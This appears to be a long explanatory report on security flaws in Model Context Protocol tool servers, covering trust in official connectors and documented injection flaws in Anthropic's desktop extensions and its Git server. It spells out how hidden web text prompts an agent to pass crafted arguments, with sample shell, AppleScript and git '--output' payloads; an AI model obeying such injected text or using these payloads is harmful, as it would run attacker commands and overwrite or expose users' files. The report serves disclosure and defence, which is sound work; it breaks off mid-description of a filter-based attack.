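# Trust in official tool servers and exploitable flaws in trusted agent components

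## Tool servers, official publishers and injection flaws

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act on other software, such as by reading a file, querying a database or changing a calendar. The model only writes text, and a separate program, the tool server, turns that text into an operation. Many agents find and call tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A year later, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. By then, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code supported the protocol.

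Organisations tend to accept a tool server when their own staff or a vendor they know built it. This is a sensible way to guard against fraud, but it may be less effective against programming mistakes. Some mistakes in a tool server let text the model wrote run as code on the machine.

### One tool call from start to finish

An AI application such as Claude Desktop contains one client for each tool server it connects to, and each client exchanges messages with its server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the application the "host". Security writers usually use that word for a machine, and "host" below always means the machine on which the tool server runs.

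Suppose a user asks an agent what is in the photos folder, and the agent has an invented server with a tool called `list_folder`.

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns a name, a description and an input schema for each tool. The schema lists the arguments and their types: here, one argument called `folder`, of type string. The server's developer decided all of this in advance.
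2. The application puts the list into the model's context next to the user's request. The model picks `list_folder` and writes the argument, `photos`.
3. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the argument. The application may ask the user for approval first.
4. The server reads the argument and acts. In this case it runs `ls`, the standard Unix program for listing files.
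5. The server returns the listing as text. The client passes it to the model, which answers the user or makes another call.

The user sets the task, but the model decides which tool to call and what inputs to send. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, describes tools as "model-controlled". It says that a human "should" always be able to deny a call, and that applications "should" show the user the tool's inputs before sending them. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "must" an obligation. The document says servers "must" validate all tool inputs, so the obligation falls on the server's developer, whose own mistake would cause the problem.

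The model cannot easily catch that mistake because it sees the tool's description but not its code. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 server projects for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. About 65% gave only the tool's basic function, and 7% included a security restriction or warning. The schema doesn't help much either, because a schema that requires a string accepts any string, including one full of quotation marks and semicolons.

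Where a server runs determines what it can do on the host. In a stdio launch, the application starts the server as a process on the user's own machine and exchanges text with it. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises applications to warn users that such servers run with the same privileges as the client. On an ordinary laptop, this gives the server access to the user's documents and often their login keys. The maintainers also recommend a sandbox, which cuts a program off from most of the machine, but neither measure is required. A remote server runs on its operator's machines with whatever rights the operator gave it. Sentry, a company that makes error-tracking software, runs its server this way. A flaw in such a server would threaten the operator's systems before anyone's laptop.

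### How prompt injection supplies the argument

A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any material the agent has fetched as one run of text. Prompt injection is text in this input that steers the model towards an attacker's aim. In *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the security non-profit OWASP distinguishes direct injection, where the user's own input alters the model's behaviour, from indirect injection, where the text arrives in an outside source such as a website or a file. Indirect injection matters more for tool servers because the attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it and needs no access to the victim's machine.

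In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may obey. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this flaw. A database engine treats instructions and data differently, so programmers can prevent SQL injection (the smuggling of commands into a database query) by passing values separately from the query. A model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training, detection and markers around untrusted text reduce the risk, but David C tells readers to distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy,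 an old term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

Suppose the user asks an agent connected to the folder server to summarise a web page, and the page contains a hidden instruction to list a folder with a very odd name. If the model follows the instruction, it passes the odd name as the argument of a tool call. Nothing has yet gone wrong on the host. The folder name is only a string, and a carefully written server would look for the folder, fail to find it and return an error.

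### How an injection flaw makes it run

Now suppose the developer took the quick way. The server pastes the argument between two quotation marks and gives the finished line to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. For the honest request, the line is:

```
ls "photos"
```

The attacker's folder name is `photos"; echo "hello`. In the same gap, it produces this:

```
ls "photos"; echo "hello"
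```

The quotation mark inside the value ends the string early, and the semicolon ends the command. The shell then runs the rest as a second command, which prints "hello". That command is harmless, but the attacker could have inserted any command the server's account is allowed to run.

An injection flaw is a defect that lets data become part of a command, query or script. *Command Injection*, a set of Rutgers University course notes, contrasts command injection with attacks that overwrite a program's memory to change what code runs. Command injection changes what command runs, using only input.

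The usual fix is for the server to run `ls` directly, without a shell, and pass the folder name as a separate argument. The whole odd string then counts as one name, and `ls` reports that no such folder exists. But if the value is `-R`, `ls` treats it as an option and lists every subfolder as well. This is called argument injection. It does little harm with `ls`, but other programs have options that write files or start further programs, and argument injection there can be as serious as shell injection.

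A sink is the dangerous operation at the end of the path, such as a call that starts a process, runs a query or fetches an address. A taint-style vulnerability is a path by which untrusted input reaches a sink without an adequate check. Shi and colleagues illustrate it with Markdownify, a server that converts web pages into Markdown, a plain-text format. Before fetching a page, the server checked only that the address was not empty. An attacker who steered the model could therefore make the server fetch pages from the internal network behind it, a flaw called server-side request forgery (SSRF). A contributor added a filter that refuses private addresses, but a user then pointed out that the filter had all the known bypasses of the project it came from. Nobody involved acted dishonestly. The flaw did not let the attacker execute code, but untrusted input still reached a sink, as in the folder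 example, with a network request as the sink instead of a shell.

The Markdownify flaw is listed as CVE-2025-5276 in CVE, a public catalogue that identifies disclosed vulnerabilities by year and number so that everyone can refer to the same defect. Records often also carry a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10, with 9 and above counted as critical. The score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow, but not how many people run the software or whether anyone has attacked it.

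Code execution by this route requires both prompt injection, which puts the attacker's text into the argument, and an injection flaw, which makes the host execute it. The attack fails if the model ignores the prompt injection, or if the folder server lacks the flaw and returns an error message instead. The agent's developer can only make prompt injection less likely, but the server's developer can remove the injection flaw altogether with decades-old techniques. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) similarly distinguishes traditional threats that AI and MCP amplify from new attacks.

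The flaw can also be dangerous without the model. The web-security company PortSwigger points out in *MCP server vulnerabilities* that a server exposed by a website accepts requests from any client able to send them. An attacker who can reach such a server can send it the bad argument directly.

### Malicious, flawed and misused servers

Some publishers release malicious servers. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who change a tool's definition after people have installed it, and servers that imitate the names of trusted ones.

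A server with no defects can also do damage. If injected text leads the model to email a confidential file to a stranger, the email tool has worked as its developer intended, so there is nothing in the server to patch. The remedy is narrower permissions or a person who checks the calls.

An honest but flawed server has a well-meaning publisher, but its code does something the publisher never intended. The discussion below focuses on such servers and mentions malicious ones only for contrast. Shi and colleagues base their threat model on the same case. They assume that the provider, the server and the connection are all uncompromised, and that the attacker can influence only the text the model reads.

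Knowing that a server comes from a reputable publisher is strong protection against malicious servers. It protects against flawed servers only as far as the publisher's engineering is good, which users can rarely see.

### What "official" can mean

A connector is a tool server that links an agent to one application or service. People call a connector official for several different reasons.

The agent's vendor may have built the tool server. Anthropic, for example, publishes its own connectors for its assistant Claude and lists them beside those of outside developers.

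A tool server may come from the protocol's own maintainers. The Model Context Protocol's repository holds seven reference servers, including Filesystem, Fetch and Git. In April 2026 its front page carried a warning that these were meant as educational examples and "not as production-ready solutions". But the same page also gave one-line commands to start them and a sample configuration for Claude Desktop. The sample included the GitHub and PostgreSQL servers, which the page listed as archived. According to the protocol's documentation, archived servers are no longer actively maintained.

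A server may also be called official because the vendor of the connected service built it. The documentation uses the heading "official integrations" only for servers that companies maintain for their own platforms. In this sense, the maintainers' own servers are unofficial. For example, their front page notes that "the official server" has replaced their archived connector for Brave's search engine.

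A listing in a vendor's catalogue is the weakest basis for trusting a tool server. Anthropic's directory labels outside connectors either Community, which means they passed automated screening, or Verified, which means reviewers also ran a functional test of each tool. Anthropic states that verification "isn't a security audit" and that developers can change their tools after the review. That wording is not quite consistent with Anthropic's *Connectors directory* page, which describes Verified connectors as reviewed for "security, reliability, and compatibility". Someone who read only that page could easily expect more than a functional test.

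The Model Context Protocol also has a catalogue, the official MCP Registry. Publishers must prove that they control the GitHub account or internet domain in the server's name, which Anthropic's directory does not require. In *The MCP Registry*, the protocol's maintainers explain that they leave security scanning of the code to package registries and to the marketplaces that reuse their data. Docker's catalogue separates "official, verified servers" from community entries. Docker goes further than checking names by tying each server it builds to an exact version of the source code and having AI agents review incoming changes. Internal connectors, which organisations build or adapt for their own use, usually appear in none of these public lists, and the MCP Registry does not accept private servers.

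The agent's vendor and the protocol's maintainers used to be hard to tell apart, because Anthropic ran the protocol. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded. Day-to-day control hardly changed. The maintainers announced in the Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) that the same people would keep making the decisions, and the protocol's governance rules give seats to individuals, not to their employers. An "official MCP server" is now the product of a steering group inside a Linux Foundation project, so "Anthropic's official server" should refer to something else. But four months after the transfer, the reference servers' front page still ended with the words "Managed by Anthropic". The change matters for attribution because researchers have found injection flaws both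 in Anthropic's desktop extensions and in the Git reference server.

### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers call a component trusted if its failure can break the security of the system, whether or not it deserves that trust. Someone who installs an unknown server without a sandbox makes it a trusted component, because the server can then do harm. A component is trustworthy if there is good evidence that it behaves securely, such as an independent code review or tests with hostile input.

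The Model Context Protocol specification requires applications to treat a server's own notes on how its tools behave as untrusted, unless they come from "trusted servers". Someone has to decide which servers are trusted, and the publisher's name is the easiest thing to go by. The name is good evidence of who wrote the code, but at best indirect evidence of whether that code pastes an argument into a shell command. A user would need to know how the publisher reviews its servers before giving the name much weight on that question.

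## Why organisations trust official and internal connectors

A publisher's good reputation protects against malice better than it protects against mistakes like the one in the folder server. Tampering, in which an outsider alters an honest publisher's connector, is a separate danger. Most of the reasons organisations have for trusting official and internal connectors offer some protection against tampering but little against mistakes.

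### Reputation, existing suppliers and the cost of audits

A vendor such as Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, would lose paying customers if it used a connector to steal their data. This risk to its reputation is strong evidence against malice. It also gives some protection against tampering, because a large vendor has the money and a strong incentive to secure its release process. The vendor also has staff who can fix a fault once someone reports it.

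The incentive is weaker for coding flaws because buyers can't see them. Okta, which sells access-control software, reported in *Survey: AI agent security is now a priority for enterprise buyers* that 98% of decision-makers said agent controls would affect their software renewals to some degree. Those controls included support for standard security protocols, which a buyer can look up on a feature list, but the list won't show whether a server pastes its arguments into a shell command. The vendor faces consequences for that mistake only after someone finds it. A good repair team is very valuable at that point, but a vendor that fixes flaws well can still ship many of them.

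Organisations often already rely on the vendor. A firm that uses Jira has already given Atlassian its tickets, so Atlassian's own connector adds no new party that could misuse them. A connector from an unknown developer would add a new party and another set of publishing accounts that an attacker could take over. But the official connector is still new code, and a web application's years of good service are weak evidence that a connector is safe when a different team may have written it in a few weeks. If the connector runs locally, it can also reach files and login keys on the user's laptop that the web application never touched.

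A code audit would reveal flaws more directly, but few buyers could audit everything they might install. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found 21,643 servers in the official MCP Registry in August 2026. Automated scanning still leaves warnings to check by hand. Kraishan ran a pattern-based scanner over the code of 14,353 servers and manually checked a sample of its warnings. Of 42 warnings about command injection, only seven were real. Audits also go out of date. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or network address while keeping the same identifier. Many of those changes may have been harmless, but someone would have to check them.

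Checking a server's popularity is easier than auditing it, but popularity is a poor substitute for an audit. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub star count and the scanner's findings. Once Kraishan adjusted for code size, age and a few other features, popular servers did slightly better.

Auditing takes time and effort, so it is reasonable to read some servers' code before others' and to start with servers from unknown publishers. This order gives no evidence about the servers left unread, and an official server that nobody has audited may have the same flaw as an unofficial one.

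### Why staff and the company network are only partial protection

An employer knows the developers of its internal connectors and can usually see who changed which line of code, so malice and outside tampering are both less likely than with a download from a stranger. The company network also keeps outsiders from calling the server directly.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering*, interviewed 20 practitioners at eight companies. Nine of the practitioners worked in financial technology and eleven in the internet industry. The financial companies avoided all external connections, and their staff reported almost no risk from outside. In the internet industry, about 80% named prompt injection and tools that exceed their permissions as the main risks. Only 20% of participants had deployed a proactive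 defence, such as a detector for prompt injection.

The financial staff have a point, because an agent that never reads outside text is hard to attack through prompt injection, but avoiding external connections does not keep out all outside text. Their companies used MCP mostly with internal task systems such as Jira, where a ticket can contain a pasted customer complaint. A firewall controls who can connect to the tool server, but it does not stop an injection in the ticket because the agent reading it is already inside the firewall. Chen and colleagues asked people about their experiences and did not test the servers, so they would have missed an injection flaw that nobody had yet exploited.

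Not all companies keep their servers on their own network. In December 2025, Stacklok surveyed 300 senior technical leaders, mostly in the United States and mostly at firms with more than 5,000 employees, for its *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026). Only a third hosted, or planned to host, all or most of their MCP servers on their own premises or in a private cloud. Slightly under half used network isolation. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found about 640 active MCP servers reachable from the internet in July 2026, some of which let callers use their tools without any credential. It is unclear how many owners meant their servers to be private.

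Internal connectors also contain other people's code. In Stacklok's survey, 59% of respondents had built or planned to build their MCP platform in-house with open-source software. Even the official development kits are disputed. The security firm OX Security argues in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* that developers cannot be expected to find a flaw in "the official SDKs they trust", while Anthropic calls the behaviour expected.

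Developers build internal servers with varying degrees of caution. The *MCP Research Report* from The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, draws on 46 survey responses collected between 11 September and 9 October 2025 and on interviews with several practitioners. An employee of Aurora, a self-driving vehicle company, said colleagues had built a few internal servers "mostly to get around Auth issues". A developer at the software company Timefold described a more cautious setup, in which the MCP server runs on separate infrastructure and can access the company's platform only as an outside client would. Both companies' servers count as internal, but Timefold's setup would contain far more of the damage from an injection flaw. Internal code also gets less outside scrutiny, since independent researchers can't report flaws in servers they have never seen.

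### What people report about their choices

Stacklok also asked which security measures organisations applied to their MCP servers. Respondents could choose more than one.

| Measure | All 300 respondents | 100 in software |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions that depend on the user's role | 62% | 67% |
| Activity logs and monitoring | 55% | 60% |
| Zero-trust control, which checks every request for access | 53% | 54% |
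| Separation from other parts of the network | 47% | 46% |
| Enforcement of legal limits on where data may go | 41% | 44% |
| Exchange of login tokens between systems | 41% | 41% |

Most of these measures limit who can use a server or what it can reach, and logging records what happened. None involves checking the server's code, so a company could adopt all six and still run the flawed folder server. Stacklok, which sells an MCP security platform, did not ask about code checks or who had published the servers. Some of the answers describe plans, as 39% of respondents had a basic understanding of MCP servers but no hands-on experience.

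The Pragmatic Engineer's respondents, who were closer to the choice of which servers to use, shared the advice to avoid those that are neither open source nor from a credible developer or company. One of them, Sirius Li, explained that tools are code and can do anything "an unscrupulous developer wants". An engineer at an electric aviation company said its security staff were very concerned about "rogue" servers. The advice suits their shared concern about malice.

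The respondents' test works less well for catching mistakes. Joshua Yoes, an engineer at the consultancy Infinite Red, told the newsletter that a security researcher had privately reported a vulnerability in the iOS Simulator server he maintains. He then hardened the server. As an open-source project from a well-meaning developer, it would have passed the test while it still had the flaw. The newsletter's team warned that official servers are "not automatically safe either".

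Respondents disagreed about whether official connectors were better than internal ones. A part-time chief technology officer recommended official integrations "as much as possible", so that companies don't have to maintain their own. A principal engineer at a startup thought it was always better to build your own, for the control. About a third of responses mentioned building or using internal servers. The respondents were 46 volunteers from one newsletter's audience, so these proportions may not hold for companies in general, but their reasons are still informative. They mentioned maintenance and control more readily than code quality.

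*Beyond the Protocol* (2025) comes closest to an experiment on how people choose servers. Its researchers built a mock directory of 13 servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people, mostly developers, researchers or students, to choose some for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen chose at least one malicious server. Participants chose about three servers each, and three picked at random would include a malicious one 71% of the time. This comparison is rough, because not every server suited the task, but it suggests that participants' judgement gave them little protection. After the researchers told them that four servers were malicious, only one participant found all four, and eight found none.

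In the interviews afterwards, at least 14 of the 20 said that star ratings, verified icons and a platform's security assurances could raise their trust and make them less watchful. Four in five thought that platforms should act as security gatekeepers. To test whether platforms do so, the researchers submitted a mock malicious server to three public directories, Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. All three accepted it, and Glama labelled it safe to use. The server's code did nothing harmful, so a code scanner had little to find, but its documentation openly described a malicious purpose.

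People don't always install official servers, despite the advice to do so. Jeremiah Lowin, who created the server-building library FastMCP, told The Pragmatic Engineer that about ten servers see heavy use, all from major developer-facing companies. In a Social Science Research Council (SSRC) policy brief covering 2,874 servers, the top ten held 45.7% of all GitHub stars, but several of the leading integrations were unofficial. Stars measure interest more than use, which may explain part of the difference from Lowin's account. Sometimes no official server exists, or it does too little. Li's company built its own connector for the error-tracking service Rollbar because there was no official one at the time, and found that the later official version was restricted to a single project.

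None of these studies measured whether buyers examine official servers less closely than community ones, and Kraishan's statistical model doesn't include official status as a predictor of flaws. The belief that organisations examine official connectors less closely is plausible, but it rests on what people say they do and on their incentives. None of the studies tested it by offering the same server under both an official name and an unknown one.

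### What directories and maintainers promise

The maintainers of the official MCP Registry openly promise little. To verify ownership, they accept a GitHub login, a record in the domain's DNS settings or a file on its website. According to the MCP Registry documentation, only an Owner of a GitHub organisation can now publish under its name. This helps guard against tampering, because previously any member could publish under that name and overwrite the organisation's servers.

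The MCP Registry maintainers remove malware and spam, but their moderation policy lists "servers with security vulnerabilities" among the things they don't remove. They advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The word "official" describes only the catalogue, but a buyer who hears "the official registry" could easily assume that the servers in it have been vetted.

Anthropic promises more for its connector directory, where its policy commits it to reviewing submissions for safety, security and compatibility, both at the start and afterwards (Anthropic, 2026). The policy's rules cover privacy, attempts to evade Claude's safeguards, hidden instructions in tool descriptions, login methods and the length of tool names. Local servers must use reasonably current versions of outside packages, which helps with known flaws in those packages, but no rule mentions injection flaws in the server's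 own code.

Anthropic's checklist for developers comes a little closer. It includes validating inputs, but under "functional quality", beside the advice on helpful error messages. To pass the functional test for the Verified label, a tool must respond successfully to valid inputs. The folder server would probably pass, because it lists `photos` correctly. Its flaw appears only when a folder's name includes a quotation mark, and a reviewer running a functional test has no particular reason to try that.

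An accurate label can reduce scrutiny. Anthropic requires developers to mark each tool as read-only or destructive where that applies, and Claude can run read-only tools without asking the user every time. A developer would correctly mark `list_folder` as read-only, but if an attacker used the injection flaw to append a command that deletes files, the user might never see the argument containing it.

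The directory's terms place most of the responsibility on the developer. Anthropic may test a connector for vulnerabilities at any time but has no obligation to monitor it. Developers must accept vulnerability reports, investigate them with reasonable care and cover Anthropic against claims arising from their software. Anthropic advises users to connect only to developers they trust, whatever a third-party connector's label, but this advice is not much help to users who consult the directory to find out whom to trust.

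Anthropic has made its wording more modest over time. A 2025 Anthropic FAQ called the directory "a trusted place to discover quality MCP servers". An earlier version of *Connector verification* described Verified connectors as reviewed "for quality and security", which the current

version replaced with "quality and compatibility". The main directory page has also stopped describing Verified connectors as reviewed for security.

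Anthropic lists new submissions to the Claude Connectors Directory as Community connectors by default. It may then consider a listing for Verified review if the connector looks highly useful to Claude's users, so the Verified checkmark partly reflects demand. Some readers take a listing to mean more than it does. *How to list your MCP server in Claude Connectors Directory*, a guide from the software company Tallyfy, equates acceptance into the directory with being "verified by Anthropic".

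The maintainers warn that the reference servers are not production-ready, but an entry headed *MCP Servers* in an online software catalogue describes the same collection as "production-ready integrations". The maintainers' own page may add to the confusion, since Model Context Protocol summarises the Filesystem server there as "secure file operations with configurable access controls". The maintainers are stricter about the archived servers, which Model Context Protocol keeps available "for historical reference only". Someone who copies a start command from a tutorial may see neither the production warning nor the notice about archived servers.

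### How far the case for official sources goes

Choosing official sources is still sensible, most clearly because it protects against impostor packages, which copy a well-known server's name but contain an attacker's code. A buyer who starts from the vendor's documentation and installs the server published under the vendor's domain will avoid nearly all of them.

The ownership check protects users only if they know the right name. Singh notes in *The State of MCP Registries* that typosquatting, the use of misspelt names to catch careless users, remains possible in the official registry. An attacker who registers a misspelt domain owns it and can pass the check.

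Checking a server's name at installation may also not protect users later. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to detect changes to a tool since the user approved it. Kraishan found that 370 servers had moved their network address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Many had probably just changed hosting provider, but the protocol would not notify users of an installed server either way. Claude does keep an existing directory connection on its original address when the listing changes, according to Anthropic, though the developer can still alter the tools at that address. Digital signatures, which software publishers have used for decades, would expose tampering with a released package, but not an injection flaw that was already there when the publisher signed it.

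There is a case for the official server even when the concern is coding flaws. The realistic alternative is often a community server whose code is just as unfamiliar and whose author is unknown, and seldom an audited server. Unless official servers turn out to have more flaws, the buyer takes on no extra risk of flaws by choosing one, and gains a vendor who can be expected to fix them.

This argument supports choosing the official server, but not giving it more access or approving its calls without checking them. In *Beyond the Protocol*, nine of the 20 participants admitted that they stopped reading warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses. One of them, the developer with security experience who had found all four malicious servers, checked "the first couple of times" and then approved everything by default.

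## Two documented cases: Anthropic's desktop extensions and its Git server

In 2025, two security companies found injection flaws in tool servers that Anthropic had published. Koi, which researches risky software extensions, found the same mistake in three connectors for Claude Desktop. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws in the reference server for Git, the program most software developers use to record changes to their code. Both companies sell security products, so readers should treat their warnings about the wider ecosystem with some caution. The flaws are well established, because Anthropic confirmed them and users received fixes.

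### How a web address became a command

A desktop extension is a zip archive containing a tool server and a file that describes it. Anthropic introduced the format so that people could install a local server with one click, without developer tools or configuration files. The announcement offered a curated directory inside Claude Desktop, with "no searching GitHub or vetting code". Anthropic's own Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes extensions were at the top of that directory and, according to Koi, had more than 350,000 downloads.

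All three extensions controlled their applications through AppleScript, a scripting language that Apple builds into macOS. When Claude asked the Chrome extension to open a page, the extension pasted the address into a one-line script:

```
tell application "Google Chrome" to open location "${url}"
```

The address replaces `${url}`. For an ordinary page, the finished script does what the developer intended:

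```
tell application "Google Chrome" to open location "https://example.com/map"
```

The extension neither checked the address nor escaped it. Escaping means marking special characters, such as quotation marks, so that an interpreter reads them as ordinary text. Now suppose the address is this:

```
https://example.com/map"& do shell script "touch /tmp/flag.txt"&"
```

The script becomes:

```
tell application "Google Chrome" to open location "https://example.com/map"& do shell script "touch /tmp/flag.txt"&""
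```

The first quotation mark inside the address ends the string early. In AppleScript, `&` joins pieces of text, so the interpreter must evaluate the expression that follows before it can open anything. That expression starts with `do shell script`, which runs a line in the shell and returns its output. The shell runs `touch`, which creates an empty file called `flag.txt` in the temporary folder. The final `&"` pairs with the template's closing quotation mark and keeps the script valid.

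Koi's proofs of concept were just as harmless. Each ran a shell command that created `/tmp/flag.txt`, but an attacker would use the same flaw to download and run a program.

The folder server had a simpler version of this flaw, and its developer could have removed it by running `ls` without a shell. That fix would not have been enough here, because the quotation mark takes effect in AppleScript, which has its own command for starting a shell. Even if the extension's own code never started a shell, building AppleScript from untrusted text could still give an attacker access to one.

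### From a web page to the user's Mac

Nobody is likely to type such an address into Claude, but Koi describes how a stranger could supply one. Its example begins with a user who has the Chrome extension and asks where to play paddle in Brooklyn.

1. Claude searches the web and reads a page that the attacker controls. The attacker may have pushed the page up the search results or broken into someone else's site.
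2. The attacker's server recognises Claude by its user agent, the label a program sends to identify itself to websites. It returns hidden text prepared for Claude.
3. The text says that, to show the user where to play, Claude should open a certain address in Chrome. The command is at the end of the address.
4. If Claude follows the instruction, it calls the extension and passes the whole address as the argument.
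5. The extension builds the script, and the command runs on the user's Mac.

Opening a map in the third step is a sensible response to a question about where to play, so the model doesn't have to agree to anything that sounds harmful. The only sign of the attack is the strange ending of the address.

Koi's proofs show that the extensions would run a command hidden in their input. They are weaker evidence for the fourth step, because Koi doesn't report how often Claude obeyed such a page. Koi also doesn't say whether Claude Desktop asked for approval before calling the extension. An approval request would have given the user a chance to stop the attack, but a user who had just asked about places to play might well have approved opening a map.

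The command faced few restrictions once it ran because Claude Desktop's extensions, unlike Chrome extensions, did not run in a sandbox. Koi says they had "full system permissions", though like other local servers they had only the privileges of the application that started them. TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* reported that LayerX, another security company, later pointed to the same lack of a sandbox when it described an attack that begins with a calendar event.

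Anthropic confirmed a CVSS score of 8.9 for the flaws, a tenth of a point below critical.

### An eight-week repair

Koi reported the flaws on 3 July 2025 through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive vulnerability reports from outside researchers. Anthropic assessed the report and began partial fixes between 14 July and 14 August. It released the full fix, version 0.1.9, on 28 August, eight weeks after the report. The new version escaped text before putting it into AppleScript. Koi verified the fix on 19 September and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*.

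Releasing the fix before publishing the flaw protected users fairly well. Claude Desktop updates its extensions automatically, so most active users had probably received the fix before attackers could read about the flaw. But neither Koi nor Infosecurity Magazine gives a CVE number for it, so a company that watches only the CVE catalogue could easily have missed it.

Anthropic later changed the escaping in a sample Chrome extension for developers. According to an unofficial copy of the code change, *fix(examples/chrome-applescript): use JSON.stringify for AppleScript string interpolation* (bryan-anthropic, 2026) replaced a hand-written escaping function with a standard one. The old function handled quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks but let tabs and other control characters through. A reviewer pointed out that only quotation marks and backslashes could help an attacker break out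 of the string, and the old function already covered both. The change was therefore a precaution and doesn't suggest that the old function had failed.

The same review lists every place where the sample puts a value into AppleScript. One of them, the identifier of a browser tab, had needed its own fix in the previous change. A developer who escapes text by hand has to remember every such place, because an attacker can exploit any that the developer forgets.

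### Three flaws in the Git server

A Git repository is a project folder containing a hidden folder called `.git`, where Git stores the project's history and settings. The server `mcp-server-git` lets an agent work with repositories through tools such as `git_log`, which shows the history, and `git_add`, which prepares files for the next saved version.

The package's public listing, Anthropic's *mcp-server-git* (2026), names Anthropic as the author and describes the server as in early development. The maintainers fairly warn that the reference servers are only educational examples, but developers copy examples. Shahar Tal, Cyata's chief executive, called the server "the one developers are expected to copy" in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026).

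Yarden Porat, a researcher at Cyata, found the first flaw, CVE-2025-68145, while reading the code to learn how official servers work. Starting the server with the `--repository` option and a project's path is meant to confine it to that project. But the model also supplies a `repo_path` argument with each tool call, and the server opened whatever repository that argument named without checking that it was the one the user had chosen. An attacker who steered the model could therefore reach any repository the server's account had access to.

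Most of the server's tools worked only on existing repositories, so they couldn't be used on ordinary folders. The second flaw, CVE-2025-68143, removed that limit because the `git_init` tool would create a repository in any folder the server could write to, including the one where a user keeps login keys. Other Git tools could then read the keys into the model's context. Cyata notes that this doesn't send the keys directly to the attacker, who would need a further step, such as getting the model to post them somewhere.

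The same tool also let an attacker make a file disappear. Git can keep several parallel versions of a project, called branches. The agent could save a file on a new branch and then switch back to the original branch, which had never contained it. Git would then remove the file from the folder, though a copy would remain in the hidden history. These steps are all normal uses of Git, but they do harm in a folder that was never meant to be a repository.

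The third flaw, CVE-2025-68144, was in `git_diff`, which compares versions of a project. Its `target` argument is normally the name of a branch or a saved version, but the server passed any value on to Git. The first line below is an honest request, and the second is an attack:

```
git diff --unified=3 main
git diff --unified=3 --output=/tmp/flag.txt
```

Git reads the second value as an option because it begins with a dash. The option `--output` writes the comparison to a file instead of displaying it. The comparison is usually empty, so Git empties the file. Cyata's example targeted `.bashrc`, which holds a user's shell settings. Cyata calls the result file deletion, but *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an advisory from the code-hosting company GitLab, more accurately calls it overwriting. The advisory adds that `git_checkout`, the tool for switching branches, passed on its arguments in the same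 way.

The maintainers removed `git_init` because the server is meant only for existing repositories, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025). To fix the path flaw, they made the server find the real location of both paths, following any links to other folders, and check that one lies inside the other, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) describes. For the third flaw, the server now rejects values that begin with a dash and uses Git to confirm that a value names a real version before using it.

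### Why a shell payload would have failed

The `git_diff` flaw is an argument injection, which does not involve a shell. People often call both argument injection and shell injection "command injection", which can lead to the wrong fix.

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) uses CVE-2025-68144 as its first case study and attributes it to "unsanitized shell execution". The sample payload starts with `--output=` but continues with a semicolon and a command that sends the host's password file to an attacker. According to the paper, the injected payload ran with the server's privileges.

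The advisory doesn't support that account. GitLab classifies the flaw as argument injection and describes its effect as overwriting files. It rates the loss of confidentiality as "none", which would make no sense if the flaw let an attacker send the password file away. The code that Cyata published doesn't support the account either. It passes the value to GitPython, a library that by default starts Git directly and keeps each argument separate. Git would treat everything after `--output=`, including the semicolon, as a file name. Because the name contains slashes, Git would look for folders that don't exist and most likely stop with an error.

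He and colleagues also advise developers to start programs directly rather than through the shell. This is good advice in general, but the Git server already did this and still had the flaw. Their other recommendation, to accept only values from an approved set, would have prevented the flaw and is close to what the maintainers did.

A community-built Git server, `git-mcp-server`, has had both kinds of flaw. Miggo, a security company, describes how several of the server's tools joined the model's values into one line of text and executed it as a shell command, so a semicolon in a value could have started a second command. OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) then recorded an argument injection in version 2.15.1, where the tools for viewing history and comparing versions accepted values such as `--output=`. Removing the shell would have fixed only the first flaw.

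### How two tools ran code together

None of the Git server's three flaws was enough by itself to run an attacker's code. Cyata managed to run code by adding a second tool that could write files. Its example used the Filesystem server, another of the reference servers, but an AI code editor's built-in file writing would also have worked.

Cyata first tried to make Git run code through a hook, a script that Git starts at certain moments, such as just before it saves a version. This failed because a hook needs a permission that marks it as a program, and neither the Filesystem server nor the code editors set that permission.

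Cyata then found filters. Git lets a project define a "clean" filter, a shell command that processes a file when the user adds it to the next version. Some teams use filters for honest purposes, such as tidying a file's format before saving it. The command is stored as plain text in the repository's settings, so the attacker needs no special permission on any file. The attack worked in outline like this:

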